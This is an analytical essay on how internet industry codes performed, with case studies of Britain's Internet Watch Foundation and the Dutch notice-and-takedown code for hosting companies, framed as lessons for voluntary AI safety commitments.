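# Internet industry self-regulation: how its codes performed, and what that suggests for AI safety codes

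## What an industry code is and how to tell whether it worked

An industry code is a published set of commitments that several firms sign. Internet companies have written such codes since the mid-1990s, when associations of access providers in Canada, Ireland and elsewhere began making various combinations of promises to act on illegal material, protect children, limit bulk e-mail and respect customers' privacy. Later codes dealt with infected computers, hate speech and disinformation. Since 2023, developers of advanced AI systems have signed similar voluntary safety commitments.

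Governments like codes because companies know their own systems and can change a rule faster than a legislature can. Critics reply that companies may have little reason to act on what they know when fixing a problem costs money. The internet codes offer some evidence on who is right, since a number of them have run for a decade or more and a few have produced usable figures.

### Self-regulation, co-regulation and the ground between

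Under self-regulation, firms write and apply their own rules and no public body can enforce them. Under co-regulation, firms write the rules or sign up to them, and a law or a regulator backs the rules. The EU institutions adopted similar official definitions in a 2003 agreement, and Cave and Marsden (2008), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodies in the Internet*, used them to study 21 internet bodies of both kinds. The agreement ruled out both methods wherever "fundamental rights or important political options" were at stake. Read literally, that would have excluded most codes on online speech. The agreement has since lapsed.

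Few real schemes sit at either end. Christopher Marsden, a legal scholar, ranked them by how much pressure government puts on the industry, using a twelve-point scale modelled on the Beaufort wind scale. At zero, engineers agree technical standards among themselves without state involvement. At the top, a statute requires an industry to regulate itself or face a regulator. Michael Latzer and Stefaan Verhulst, who study communications policy, divided the same range into five types: co-regulation, self-regulation with state support, collective self-regulation by an industry, rules that a single company sets for itself, and self-help by users. Most internet codes belong to the second or third type, and some have moved between types. Inhope, the international association of hotlines (bodies that receive reports of illegal content, check them and pass them to hosts and police), is an industry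 initiative that receives EU funding.

Writers disagree about how much pressure firms can be under before a scheme stops counting as self-regulation. *Content Moderation* (2021), a guidance note from the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which most European states belong, uses the term only when companies act without direct or indirect state pressure. *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?* (2021), by the management scholars Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie, applies it to any rule that firms impose on themselves, even under threat. Hardly any well-known internet code meets the stricter definition. For example, the European Commission convened and negotiated a code to keep advertising off websites that infringe copyright, and warned in 2015 that a law might follow if the code fell short, but still called it self-regulatory. Whether a code is self-regulation is easier to judge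 by who can punish the firms that sign it than by how freely they signed.

### Why internet firms sign

A company that stores other people's posts could in principle be sued or prosecuted over their contents. The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 exempted such hosts from liability if they had no actual knowledge of the illegal material and, once they learned of it, quickly removed it or blocked access. Firms that merely carry traffic received a broader exemption. As Simpson shows in *The limits of internet self-regulation*, EU legislators did not prescribe how removal should work and expected the mechanism to come from "voluntary agreements between all parties concerned".

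That left open who may send a notice, what it must contain, and how many hours a host has to act. A code on notice and takedown, in which a host removes content after being told it is illegal, can settle these questions, and a host that follows the agreed procedure can show a court that it did so. The immunity also has drawbacks. A host that looks for illegal material may acquire the knowledge that makes it liable, and a host that receives a doubtful notice usually takes less risk by deleting the post than by leaving it up.

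American law is more generous. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms from liability for most of what their users post, even after someone notifies them of it, although copyright has its own notice rules. American platforms therefore gain less from a takedown code, but they could lose more if the law changes. In 2018 Congress removed the protection from platforms that knowingly assist online sex trafficking, and the video site Pornhub responded by hiring more human moderators. By 2020 the heads of Facebook, Google and Twitter accepted that Section 230 needed amending. Cusumano and colleagues interpret this as an effort to shape a change that the executives expected anyway.

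Fear of legislation has produced codes in other industries too. In the early 1990s Joseph Lieberman, a US senator, introduced a bill to create a government commission that would rate video games, and told the industry that he would push it through unless the companies rated the games themselves. They set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which audits shops and can fine publishers up to $1 million.

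Reputation matters most when a firm depends on advertisers for revenue. In 2017, advertisers pulled their money from YouTube after their brands appeared beside extremist videos, and YouTube tightened its rules. Firms also sign codes to share costs. Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Microsoft built a common database of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of terrorist images and videos, so that when one company finds a file, the others can recognise it. By 2020 the database held about 300,000 hashes. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has pointed out that firms are also attracted to acting together because no single company takes all the blame when platforms make the same decision on a hard case.

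### The free-rider problem

The benefits of a code often spread to firms that do nothing for it. If most hosting companies in a country clean up their networks, the whole industry's reputation improves, which also helps a company that spent nothing, known as a free rider. Ian Maitland argued in 1985 that the fear of free riders holds back even willing managers, because they can't be sure that competitors will interpret their obligations as strictly.

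Suppose an industry has three firms of equal size, and complying with its code costs each firm €6 million a year. Each firm that complies raises public trust in the industry, which is worth €4 million a year to each of the three, whether or not it complies itself. If all three comply, each gains €12 million, pays €6 million and ends up €6 million ahead. But a firm that drops out while the other two comply still gains €8 million and pays nothing. Whatever the others do, a firm that complies pays €6 million and gets back only €4 million from its own effort, so each does better by staying out. All three therefore stay out and gain nothing, although each would be better off if all complied.

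Two kinds of pressure can change this. In the first case, unless all three firms comply, there is a one-half chance that parliament will pass a law costing each firm 10, so each firm's expected loss is 5. In the second case, there is no threat of a law, but a business partner, such as a payment company, penalises any firm outside the code by 3. The table shows one firm's result in each case, first if it complies and then if it stays out.

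| Other firms that comply | No pressure | Threat of law | Private sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 or 0 | −7 or −5 | −2 or −3 |
| One | 2 or 4 | −3 or −1 | 2 or 1 |
| Both | 6 or 8 | 6 or 3 | 6 or 5 |

Under the threat of law, a firm does best to comply only if both of the others do. Universal compliance becomes stable, and would remain so at any probability of legislation above one in five. Universal refusal is also stable, because a firm that complies alone pays its 6 and still faces the law. The firms therefore need some way to assure one another that they will comply, such as a trade association that publishes who is complying. They also need to be few, because one defector among three knows it can trigger legislation that affects everybody, while one among three hundred can expect to go unnoticed. The private sanction requires neither assurance nor a small number of firms.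 It falls on the defector alone and exceeds the 2 that a firm saves by staying out, so each firm does better to comply whatever the others do.

Firms are rarely equal. If one of the three is a household name that gains 7 instead of 4 from each firm that complies, it will comply without any pressure, for a net gain of 1. The two smaller firms will then gain 4 each without complying. Under this model, we would expect all the signatories of a code to be large and well known, with the worst offenders outside it.

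The chemical industry came close to that pattern. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, American manufacturers launched Responsible Care, a code with weak monitoring, and studies found that it mostly failed to bring substantial environmental improvements. A few big companies cared about the industry's image, but many small ones had little stake in it. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and earned a much better reputation for raising safety. They were backed by a federal regulator that could punish defectors, but they were also fewer and more alike than the chemical companies, so it is unclear how much the regulator contributed.

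Evidence from internet providers is thinner but points the same way. *Comparative Analysis of International Co- and Self-Regulation in Communications Markets* (Latzer, Price and colleagues, 2007), written for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, compared provider codes in Ireland, Canada, Hong Kong and New Zealand. The Irish code, which carried strong powers to punish breaches, had solid support from industry and government. Canadian providers had written the first code of this type, but their enthusiasm had faded. Adoption tended to be lower in crowded, competitive markets. New Zealand was an exception, as its providers had repeatedly failed to adopt a code despite comparatively favourable conditions.

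Private sanctions can work fast. In December 2020, after the New York Times reported that Pornhub was carrying videos of child rape, Visa and Mastercard announced that they would stop processing payments on the site. Within a week Pornhub had restricted uploads to verified users and deleted almost 9 million of its 13.5 million videos. Four US senators had introduced a bill against such companies the day after the article appeared, so the card companies' decision was probably not the only cause.

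### How far a threat of law helps

Cusumano and colleagues conclude from cases like these that self-regulation works best when combined with a credible threat of government regulation. They think firms are most likely to regulate themselves when the threat is real and the cost of compliance is bearable. Most firms see little reason to act without a threat, and they would rather lobby and litigate if compliance would hurt them badly.

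The paper describes its sample as "small and exploratory", and it is not random. It has about ten cases, among them film and video game ratings, broadcast advertising, airline booking systems, eBay and the terrorist content database. All the pre-internet industries faced a threat of government intervention, so the pre-internet half of the sample can't show what an industry would have done without one. The classification of cases is also open to argument. Limits on tobacco advertising are counted as fitting the theory, yet by the paper's own account the cigarette companies' guidelines had minimal effect, and the advertisements left American television in 1971 because Congress banned them. eBay fits awkwardly because it tightened its rules against fraud in 1999, when most federal lawmakers opposed regulating online trade. It also dominated online auctions, so it received the gains from greater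 trust itself and had hardly any competitors who could free-ride on its efforts.

Sharma, Teret and Brownell's 2010 comparison of codes in forestry, fishing, tobacco, soft drinks and fast food seems to contradict the finding outright. Codes did well where an industry needed rules for its own business and government had not provided them. Codes that firms adopted to keep government out tended to fail. The Council of Europe finds this logical, since such a code is meant to prevent a law and has served its purpose once the law is off the agenda.

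Both findings can be true. A threat gives firms a reason to sign a code, but they have a reason to perform only while the threat lasts and somebody is checking results closely enough to carry out the threat.

### Judging a code by its results

Seven questions are enough to assess any code. Who signed, and how much of the problem are they responsible for? What did they promise, and is the wording precise enough for an outsider to tell if they broke it? Who measured the results? Did they measure activity or outcomes? What would have happened without the code? What happened to the firms that did not sign? Did legislation follow?

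An activity measure counts what firms did, such as notices handled or posts labelled. An outcome measure tracks the harm, such as the number of infected computers or the hours that an illegal image stayed online. Codes usually report activity figures because firms already have them, but these figures are easy to misread. Facebook acted on 6.3 million pieces of terrorist content in the first quarter of 2020 and 8.7 million in the second. The rise came from changes to its detection technology, and it doesn't show whether there was more such content on Facebook or whether fewer people saw it. Even a fully adopted code can have a poor outcome. Film ratings are standard in American cinema, yet one study found more gun violence in films rated PG-13, which children may attend alone, than in films rated R. The tests that Latzer and colleagues applied to internet codes, adoption and action, also measure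 what firms do rather than the harm.

It is harder still to estimate what would have happened without the code. Complaints of fraud on eBay fell from 30 to 25 per million listings in 2000, after the company tightened its rules. But federal and local authorities were pursuing auction fraud in the same period, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the drop came from the rules. Comparing signatories with other firms is better. If infections fall by 30% among the customers of signatories and by 25% among the customers of other providers, the code's estimated effect is roughly 5 percentage points. Even that figure may mislead. Firms that sign are often those that were already doing the work, which makes the code look more effective than it is. Other firms may also copy the signatories or benefit from their efforts, which makes it look less effective.

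Outsiders also matter because of displacement, where harm moves to another firm or country instead of falling. Some Belgian internet providers once signed a code under which they dropped online discussion groups that a rights holders' organisation accused of copyright infringement. Users tracked the removals, published a list of the dropped groups as a guide to the best places for pirated files, and reached them through other providers. A count of removals would have made the code look successful even though users could still get to the groups.

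The seventh question is about escalation, the step from a voluntary code to binding law or to a code that law refers to. Escalation can mean that the code failed, or that legislators learned from it which rules were workable. Simpson describes such a shift in the EU, where the Digital Services Act of 2022 replaced a largely self-regulatory regime with public supervision and gave the Commission direct power over the largest platforms and search engines. The EU's codes on hate speech and disinformation later became part of that system.

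### What the Council of Europe asks of a code

The Council of Europe note recommends that a scheme be open about its targets, who holds power within it and how independent it is. Its benchmarks should be clear, objective and independently verified. Firms should report publicly, outside auditors should check whether they keep to the code and make progress towards its goals, and firms that fall short should face appropriate sanctions. Independent oversight should continue for the life of the scheme. The note also warns governments against treating the speed or number of deletions as proof of success.

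The note also calls for redress, which a code on speech needs but a code on fighting spam can largely do without. Anyone whose post is removed, or whose complaint does not lead to a removal, should be told the precise basis for the decision and have access to affordable adjudication, with the courts always available. The note favours co-regulation where public policy is at stake, because a public authority can insist on more openness than companies would volunteer. In 2026 the organisation went further towards law with a recommendation to its member states, *Online Safety and Empowerment of Users and Content Creators*.

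These criteria are sensible, but the core list comes from the 2010 study of food, tobacco, forestry and fishing, and the note's explanatory memorandum describes a similar analysis of internet codes as "very overdue". Even a well-designed code may not be carried out as designed. The Commission's code on advertising and copyright looked excellent on paper, with performance indicators and independent assessment of compliance. Yet four years after the guiding principles were adopted, the Commission could not tell a member of the European Parliament whether the signatories had kept their commitments.

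## The Internet Watch Foundation and the hotlines against child abuse images

In 1996, British internet providers agreed on one of the oldest internet codes, which deals with child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning photographs, films and now computer-generated images of the sexual abuse of children. The code created the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that runs the UK's hotline for reporting CSAM. The IWF also records where the pages it finds are stored, so the code's results can be measured as well as its activity.

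### A police warning and the industry's answer

In the summer of 1996 the vice squad of London's Metropolitan Police asked internet providers to drop 134 newsgroups, public discussion boards whose messages each provider copied onto its own servers. A chief inspector warned many of the providers by letter that they could face prosecution, The Independent reported at the time. According to the IWF's *Our history*, the police believed that providers who stored indecent photographs of children might be publishing them, an offence under the Protection of Children Act 1978. Demon Internet, the largest provider, refused to drop the groups. Many providers called the request censorship and argued that the contents would move to groups with more innocent names, where children might come across them.

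That September, talks between providers, police and two government departments produced a compromise. ISPA, LINX and the Safety-Net Foundation (1996), in *R3 Safety-Net*, proposed an independent body that would take complaints from the public, check them and tell providers which items to remove. ISPA was a trade association with 60 members, and LINX represented the 28 largest providers. Peter Dawe, a former chairman of the provider Pipex, had set up the Safety-Net Foundation, and a charitable trust in his name offered up to £500,000 to start the work. The three organisations openly stated that an agreed standard of reasonable conduct could give providers a defence against the charge of knowingly letting criminals use their services. On the day of the announcement, a Home Office minister said the government would watch the results and consider whether it needed to do more.

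The hotline opened in December 1996, but industry support for it was less binding than it appeared. The children's charity Childnet International's *Review of the Internet Watch Foundation*, written when the hotline was barely two years old, pointed out that the London Internet Exchange (LINX) had only statements of best practice, with no consequences for members who ignored them. The Internet Services Providers' Association (ISPA) was still amending its code to require removal, and some providers belonged to neither association. Childnet wanted the government to step in if the industry would not adopt binding rules.

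The IWF has never had the power to punish anyone, but British hosts still removed child abuse images quickly. A host that ignored a notice could no longer claim ignorance, so the criminal law supplied the sanction that the code lacked.

Internet companies pay for most of the Internet Watch Foundation's (IWF) work through membership fees, and for many years the European Commission contributed too. The IWF had 228 members at the end of 2025. Early on, it tried to limit the funders' influence with two boards, one for the companies that paid and one made up largely of outsiders, each able to veto the other.

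### How a report travels

Someone who comes across a suspected image sends the hotline its web address. An analyst looks at the page and decides whether it breaks UK law. If it does, the analyst traces the server that stores the file, because deleting the file there also removes it from every forum or blog that displays it.

When the server is in Britain, the hotline checks with the police, who may need to secure evidence, and then sends the hosting company a notice. In 2020 the IWF found 180 pages hosted in Britain, but in 35 cases the material had gone or moved to another country before police permission arrived, according to the IWF's *UK-hosted child sexual abuse*. When the server is abroad, the report goes to the hotline in that country or, if there is none, to the police.

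While a page is still up, the IWF puts its address on a list that internet providers use to block access. The list held 6,923 addresses on an average day in 2025, according to the IWF's *Children and victims of child sexual abuse are being failed, warns charity*. Members can also use a database of more than 3 million hashes to detect copies of known images when someone uploads them.

### Britain's share of the material

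By the IWF's count, Britain hosted 18% of the world's known child sexual abuse material in 1996 and 0.04% in 2018, the lowest share on record. The IWF's *UK hosted child sexual abuse imagery* and *Geographic Insights* give the figures for 2024 and 2025.

| Year | Pages on British servers | Share of all pages the IWF confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | – | 18% |
| 2018 | 41 | 0.04% |
| 2020 | 180 | 0.1% |
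| 2024 | 987 | 0.34% |
| 2025 | 951 | 0.3% |

The early and late figures in the table are not quite comparable, because nearly all the early reports concerned newsgroup messages, whereas the later figures count web pages. The British share also depends on how thoroughly the IWF searches for material hosted elsewhere. In 2018 it found a record 105,047 pages because its search technology had improved, which lowered the British percentage. The British numbers are now so small that a single website accounted for most of the increase in 2024, and that site was offline within 24 hours of analysts finding it. Even so, a few hundred pages a year is very little for a country with a large hosting industry.

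It is much less clear how far the hotline caused the fall. The IWF's *Fight against online child sexual abuse content being won* (2018), which presents a briefing by the think tank Demos, credits the industry's self-regulation, but only with the words "it is thought". Two other changes could also explain the fall. Possessing the material was already a crime, but in 2001 the maximum sentence rose from six months in prison to five years, and by 2003 Britain's share was below 1%. Storage also became cheap and plentiful in other countries, so distributors had less reason to use a British server.

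Comparisons with other countries weaken the claim that a hotline on the British model is necessary, though they don't settle the question. In 2025 the IWF traced 39 pages to Italy, 25 to Spain and 40 to Canada, all far fewer than to Britain. Italy's hotline passes reports to the police, possibly without assessing them. Germany hosted 18,401 pages and France 20,475, although both have hotlines and strict laws. The Netherlands, with a hotline and one of Europe's biggest hosting industries, had 46% of the total in 2018. The size and price of a country's hosting market seem to matter a good deal.

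The hotline's contribution is easiest to see in how quickly hosts remove pages. In 2025 British hosts removed more than 88% of reported pages within 24 hours, and the quickest removal took one minute. These times are measured from when the IWF sends the notice, so they leave out the time spent waiting for the police. A law against possession gives a host a reason to delete an image it knows about, but someone has to find the image and tell the right company, and the hotline does that every day.

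### The worldwide picture

Fast removal in one country may only push the material into another. Childnet expected this in the 1990s, when it compared the problem to drug dealers who change streets to avoid the police. Worldwide, the IWF's numbers have kept rising. The IWF (2026) says its analysts assessed 451,210 reports in 2025 and confirmed that 311,610 showed CSAM or led to it. Of the 310,437 pages involved, 63% were on servers in the European Union.

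The IWF warns against reading these figures as a measure of how much CSAM exists. Its own searches produced 64% of the reports it assessed in 2025, so the total depends partly on staff numbers, software and where analysts choose to look. Bulgaria's share rose from 9% to 28% in a year because of a few sites.

INHOPE, the hotlines' association, ranks countries very differently for the same year. Its *Annual Report 2025* attributes 36% of confirmed material to the Netherlands and 5% to Bulgaria, while the IWF's figures are 11% and 28%. INHOPE counts single images and videos where the IWF counts pages, and INHOPE's members receive different reports. Neither ranking can show whether British removals reduced the amount of CSAM worldwide.

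Removal is also often temporary. Distributors register spare domain names in advance and put the same files back online at an address with a new ending, such as .net in place of .com. The IWF recorded 514 such moves by commercial sites in 2025, 74% more than the year before.

### Why sites abroad stayed up for weeks

The best evidence on what makes removal fast comes from two Cambridge computer scientists, Moore and Clayton (2008), whose *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* compared how long different kinds of criminal website survived. For CSAM they used the IWF's logs of 2,585 website domains reported during 2007, nearly all outside Britain. An automated system checked daily whether the images were still there, and staff confirmed each removal by hand. Moore and Clayton counted the hours from the first report to the first removal.

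For comparison, the researchers collected data on phishing sites, which imitate a bank or shop to steal customers' passwords, and on several other frauds. The figures for ordinary phishing include only the sites that one e-commerce company knew were imitating two of its well-known brands.

| Type of site | Sites | Mean life (hours) | Median life (hours) | Who pursued removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
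| Phishing on hacked computers | 105 | 3.5 | 0 | The imitated company |
| Phishing on free web hosting | 240 | 4.3 | 0 | The imitated company |
| Phishing by the "rock-phish" gang | 821 | 70.3 | 33 | Several banks at once |
| Phishing on "fast-flux" networks | 314 | 96.1 | 25.5 | Usually one bank |
| Fake escrow agents | 696 | 222.2 | 24.5 | Volunteers |
| Recruitment of money launderers | 67 | 308.2 | 188 | Volunteers |
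| CSAM | 2,585 | 719 | 288 | Hotlines and police |
| Illegal pharmacies on fast-flux networks | 82 | 1,370.7 | 1,404.5 | Nobody, as far as they could tell |

A median of 0 means that more than half of the sites were gone before the researchers could visit them. CSAM sites lasted a mean of 30 days and a median of 12. Fifty-four of them had not come down by April 2008, and images reappeared on 41% of the domains within 24 weeks.

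Moore and Clayton concluded that the removal of a website depends mostly on how badly somebody wants it gone. A bank loses money while a fake copy of its website is up, so it hires specialists who e-mail the host and telephone if they get no answer within minutes or hours. No law prescribes what a phishing notice must contain, and courts rarely get involved. The technology behind a site matters less than this motive. On a fast-flux network, a site's address keeps switching between many hacked computers, which makes it hard to shut down. Criminals used such networks for both phishing and illegal pharmacies, yet the pharmacies lasted 14 times longer.

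The sites that recruited people to launder stolen money harmed every bank, so the free-rider problem applied and the banks left them to volunteers.

Hotline staff care a great deal about removing child abuse images, but national borders got in their way. Inside Britain, the IWF contacted hosts directly, and they reportedly removed material within 48 hours. When a site was hosted abroad, the IWF told the British police, who passed the report to the police of that country, who might then pass it to a local force. The IWF also informed the foreign hotline if there was one. The United States hosted about half of the sites, but its hotline sent notices only to its member companies.

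The IWF told the researchers that it would be "treading on other people's toes" if it wrote to foreign hosts itself. In *Child Sexual Abuse Image Website Takedown Times*, a talk he gave to the IWF that September, Clayton objected that nobody else had authority over Polish providers either, and that the IWF had no formal authority even in Britain. The founders had planned to alert foreign providers directly, according to their 1996 proposal.

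The gap is probably smaller than the top rows of the table suggest. Phishing sites on free hosting that the company had missed lasted 115 hours on average, so CSAM sites lasted about six times as long as those, not 150 times. The researchers also didn't know how the CSAM sites were hosted. If many used evasive methods, the fair comparison is with the rock-phish and fast-flux rows, and the CSAM sites lasted seven to ten times as long. A reader of Clayton's blog post *Slow removal of child sexual abuse image websites* suggested that police might have left some sites running to identify visitors. Clayton agreed that this happened but thought it could explain at most 2,500 sites a year. His criticism of the procedure still holds after these corrections.

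### How INHOPE tackled the border problem

INHOPE grew out of a forum that Childnet ran in the late 1990s with European Commission money. It had hotlines in 29 countries when Moore and Clayton wrote, and by the end of 2025 it had 57 hotlines in 52 countries. The hotlines exchange reports through a shared system called ICCAM. An analyst in one country enters the address of an illegal page, and the system alerts the hotline in the country where the server is. Staff there check the server's location and the national law before contacting the police, the host or both.

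INHOPE's *Notice & Takedown* showed in 2020 that national procedures still differed widely. In Bulgaria the police sent the removal request and did not tell the hotline whether it had worked. In Lithuania an ethics board had to approve each request. But some hotlines had begun contacting foreign hosts themselves, as Moore and Clayton recommended. Two German hotlines wrote to the host if a page was still up 48 working hours after they alerted the partner hotline, and others did the same. The IWF's analysts now also describe contacting foreign hosts and, when a small host is hard to reach, going to a larger company that supplies it.

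INHOPE says that a local hotline cuts removal times from as many as 41 days to as few as 1.4, but those are the extremes. Its other figures for 2025 show that hosts received 76% of reported addresses within a day, but only 10% of the material came down that quickly, and 69% took more than a week. Hotlines enter these times by hand and give the task low priority, so the true delays may be shorter. If the figures are roughly right, though, notices now arrive promptly and the hosts cause most of the delay. INHOPE itself mentions uncooperative hosting locations, and better exchange of reports between hotlines can do little about hosts that ignore notices.

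### The Wikipedia block

Blocking gives the IWF, a private charity, some say over what people in Britain can read. In December 2008 it received a complaint about the Wikipedia article on *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the German rock band Scorpions whose original cover shows a naked young girl. IWF analysts judged the picture potentially illegal and added the page to the blocking list. Several large providers applied the list by sending all their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few intermediary servers, so edits from much of Britain appeared to come from a handful of addresses. Wikipedia's administrators could no longer tell vandals from other anonymous users of those providers, so they barred all of them from editing. Some readers who tried to open the article got an ordinary error message and could not tell that it was blocked.

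Wikipedia's parent foundation appealed, and after four days the IWF took the page off the list. The IWF still considered the image potentially illegal, but took into account how old and widely available the image was. It also admitted that the block had drawn more people to the image.

Critics objected that the IWF worked without a judge, kept its list secret, and had blocked a page without telling its publisher. *Internet Watch Foundation*, a page by the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group, calls the list a blacklist that providers use to censor their services. The IWF's defenders reply that it applies a narrow criminal law written by Parliament, that publishers can appeal, and that publishing the list would help offenders find the images.

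Removing the intermediary might also make things worse. In June 2008 three American providers agreed with New York's attorney general to act against CSAM in newsgroups. Time Warner dropped newsgroups altogether, and Sprint dropped a whole family of them, most of which had nothing to do with abuse. A list of individual pages is much more precise.

The defence is convincing for the great majority of cases, because hardly anyone disputes that the images are illegal. It would be much weaker for libel or copyright, and Childnet had urged the IWF to stay out of both. But the complaint about missing safeguards was justified. In 2013 the IWF asked Ken Macdonald, a former head of the public prosecution service, to examine whether its work complied with human rights law. He concluded that the courts could review its decisions as if it were a public body, and recommended that a retired judge make the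 final decision on appeals. The IWF accepted the recommendation.

### What the Online Safety Act changed

For 27 years the British system relied on notices, and a company that had received none had no general duty to look for CSAM. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires search engines and services on which users share content to assess the risk of illegal material and take proportionate measures against it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It also writes the codes of practice that describe suitable measures, which goes further than co-regulation.

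The Act also reaches companies that would never have joined voluntarily. It covers more than 100,000 services, according to Digital Watch's *UK's Ofcom prioritises child protection and AI moderation under Online Safety Act*, while the IWF has 228 members. This wider reach matters most for small image-hosting services, which made up 77% of the sites the IWF acted against in 2025. Ofcom has been investigating one of them, Im.ge, over its handling of CSAM, according to Mondaq's *December online safety roundup*.

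Much of what the codes require began as voluntary practice among IWF members. The first codes, published in December 2024, required platforms to scan for known images. In *IWF welcomes Ofcom duties, but warns more needed*, Ray-Hill (2024), then the charity's interim head, wrote that the codes should have been more ambitious. Since April 2026, services have also had to report the CSAM they detect to the National Crime Agency. In November 2026 the responsible minister, Murray (2026), put further measures before Parliament in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*. These extend scanning for known images to pornography services, recommend technology that can detect new images, and call for platforms to ban users who share such material.

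The regulator has not taken over any of the charity's work. The charity signed an agreement with Ofcom in November 2025 on how it can help with enforcement, and it still sends the notices. It is too early to say whether the Act has reduced the harm. The number of pages on British servers fell by 4% in 2025, but one website can move that figure by far more. The figure also covers only files stored in Britain, so it would not reflect any change in how often people in Britain come across CSAM on platforms that keep their files abroad.

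## The Dutch notice-and-takedown code for hosting companies

The Netherlands is a better guide than Britain to how a code performs where the problem is large, because Britain stores so little known CSAM. Around 2020, Dutch servers held between 76% and 90% of the CSAM that hotlines found in Europe, according to INHOPE figures quoted in *CSAM Hosting Monitor* (Lone, Gañán and van Eeten, 2023). The Dutch government attributes this to a good business climate and direct connections to undersea cables, which attract honest and dishonest customers alike. The children's charity Terre des Hommes adds, in *New report states the Netherlands hosts most of Europe's Child Sexual Abuse Material*, that strong detection partnerships may make the Dutch share look larger compared with countries where fewer people search for CSAM.

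Dutch hosting companies have had a voluntary code since 2008. Researchers later measured how fast each company removed CSAM and published the companies' names. Since July 2024, a regulator has been able to punish companies that leave it online.

### The 2008 procedure

ECP, a platform where Dutch companies and public bodies work together on digital policy, drew up the code with internet providers and the government. The *Notice-and-Take-Down Code of Conduct* (2008) covered every kind of illegal content, from criminal images to material that breached civil law.

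Anyone who objected to something online was supposed to approach the person who had posted it. If that failed, they were to try the owner of the website, then the company that hosted the site, and finally the company that connected the host to the internet. In the notice, they had to give the web address, explain why the content was unlawful and say why they were sending it to that company rather than another.

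The company then asked whether the content was "unequivocally unlawful". If it was, the company removed it immediately. If it clearly wasn't, the company told the complainant why. In doubtful cases it passed the complaint to its customer and asked the customer to delete the content or contact the complainant. If the customer and complainant could not agree, the company could take the content down or hand over the customer's name. The explanatory notes suggested five working days as a reasonable limit for judging disputed cases.

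Compliance was voluntary, and the drafters accepted that there could be "no formal enforcement". They expected companies to join because a standard procedure would save work and reduce the risk of being sued. Companies that used the code were to announce it themselves. The 2026 edition still lists trade associations, ministries and other organisations as supporters, but not individual hosts, so it is hard to compare hosts that use the code with the rest of the industry.

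The code's test of whether content was unlawful worked badly for CSAM. Looking at such images is a crime in the Netherlands, so a host could hardly examine them to apply the test. A host that deleted a customer's files by mistake also risked a claim for damages, and the code allowed it to ask the complainant to cover any such claim before it acted.

### The 24-hour norm

On 27 March 2018, officials, companies and academics met at a round table on the hosting of CSAM. They agreed that hosts should remove it within 24 hours of a notice, and that the public should know which companies hosted it and how fast they reacted.

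An addendum to the code followed in December. Signatories would take down whatever the Dutch hotline, now called Offlimits, identified as CSAM, as its chair explained in *Notice and Take Down Code revised to aid fight against child pornography*, published by SIDN, which runs the .nl internet domain. Hosts no longer had to judge the images, and the addendum freed the hotline from liability for mistaken notices.

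A host that missed the deadline still faced no penalty under the code. Criminal law added less pressure than in Britain, where a host that had received a notice could no longer claim ignorance. Dutch law bars the prosecution of an intermediary as such if it obeys an official order to disable access, according to a government study of negligent hosts published by the upper house of parliament (Eerste Kamer, 2025). A hotline notice is not an official order, so it seems a host could ignore the notice and keep its protection by obeying any order that followed.

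The government hoped publicity would supply the missing pressure. From October 2018, researchers at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) built a monitor that tracked which companies hosted CSAM. In June 2020 the justice minister warned that time was running out for hosts and their customers. That October he sent parliament the first public report, which named the companies.

Publicly naming a company works like the private sanction in the three-firm example, but it harms the company only as much as its customers, banks and suppliers react, so a host whose clients do not care about its reputation loses little.

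### How the monitor tied an address to a host

The web address of an illegal image does not show which company runs the server. The Dutch hotline checked each report and traced the server much as the IWF does, then sent notices to the host and, where it had a contact, to the website's owner.

The researchers looked up the server's IP address in the register of RIPE NCC, which allocates such addresses in Europe. The entry listed the organisation responsible and an e-mail address for complaints. They counted the page against that organisation only if the hotline had sent its notice to that e-mail address, so companies were not blamed for notices sent elsewhere. A host was not held responsible for IP addresses if it had formally passed that responsibility to a customer and recorded this in the register.

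The software ran on the hotline's own computers, so no illegal links left the hotline. The published reports name hosts but identify websites only by random numbers.

Hotline staff, rather than software, checked whether images were still online, because many sites use puzzles to keep out automated visitors and the results had to be reliable enough to hold against a company. On working days from 4 November to 22 December 2022, TU Delft drew a sample from the previous working day's notices. Staff visited each sampled page in the afternoon, more than 24 hours after the notice, and went back a day later if the image was still up. On busy days the researchers deliberately included small hosts that a simple random sample would have missed.

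Any errors in timing favoured the hosts, so the true rate of compliance with the norm was probably a little lower than the published one. A visit after 26 hours counted as a check at 24 hours. Staff did not work weekends, so an image reported on Friday counted as removed within a day if it was gone by Monday.

Naming companies also improved the data. In autumn 2021 IP Volume, a host registered in the Seychelles, asked for the notices the monitor had counted against it and compared them with its own logs. The comparison revealed wrong time stamps and missing notices, so the researchers corrected the figures for every host. The five largest remained the same.

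### What the checks found

An earlier *CSAM Hosting Monitor* (Lone, Gañán and van Eeten, 2022) reported that in the winter of 2021–22 hosts removed 87% of the sampled addresses within a day. A year later, the rate had fallen by more than half.

| | December 2021 – January 2022 | November – December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses checked | 6,268 | 2,971 |
| Hosts | 33 | 39 |
| Websites | 70 | 188 |
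| Removed within 24 hours | 87% | 40% |
| Removed between 24 and 48 hours | 3% | 4% |
| Still online after 48 hours | 10% | 56% |

Hosts varied widely around the 2022 average. Of the 39 hosts, 17 removed more than 80% of their sampled addresses within a day, 16 removed less than 20%, and six fell in between. Lone and colleagues concluded that a host that makes an effort can get most of the material removed quickly.

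Small numbers exaggerate this split. Eight hosts had only one address in the sample, so they could score only 0% or 100%. Among the 15 hosts with at least ten addresses, six scored above 80%, five scored below 20% and four scored in between. The gap between the best and worst hosts is still real. Amarutu Technology, the largest source of Dutch CSAM in 2022, had 1,019 addresses in the sample and removed 4% of them within a day.

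The average also depended heavily on a few companies and websites. Without Amarutu, it would have been 59%. A single website accounted for half of all the addresses that were still up after 48 hours. The researchers oversampled small hosts and undersampled large ones, so the 40% applies only to the sample and is not an estimate of the share of all Dutch CSAM that hosts removed in time.

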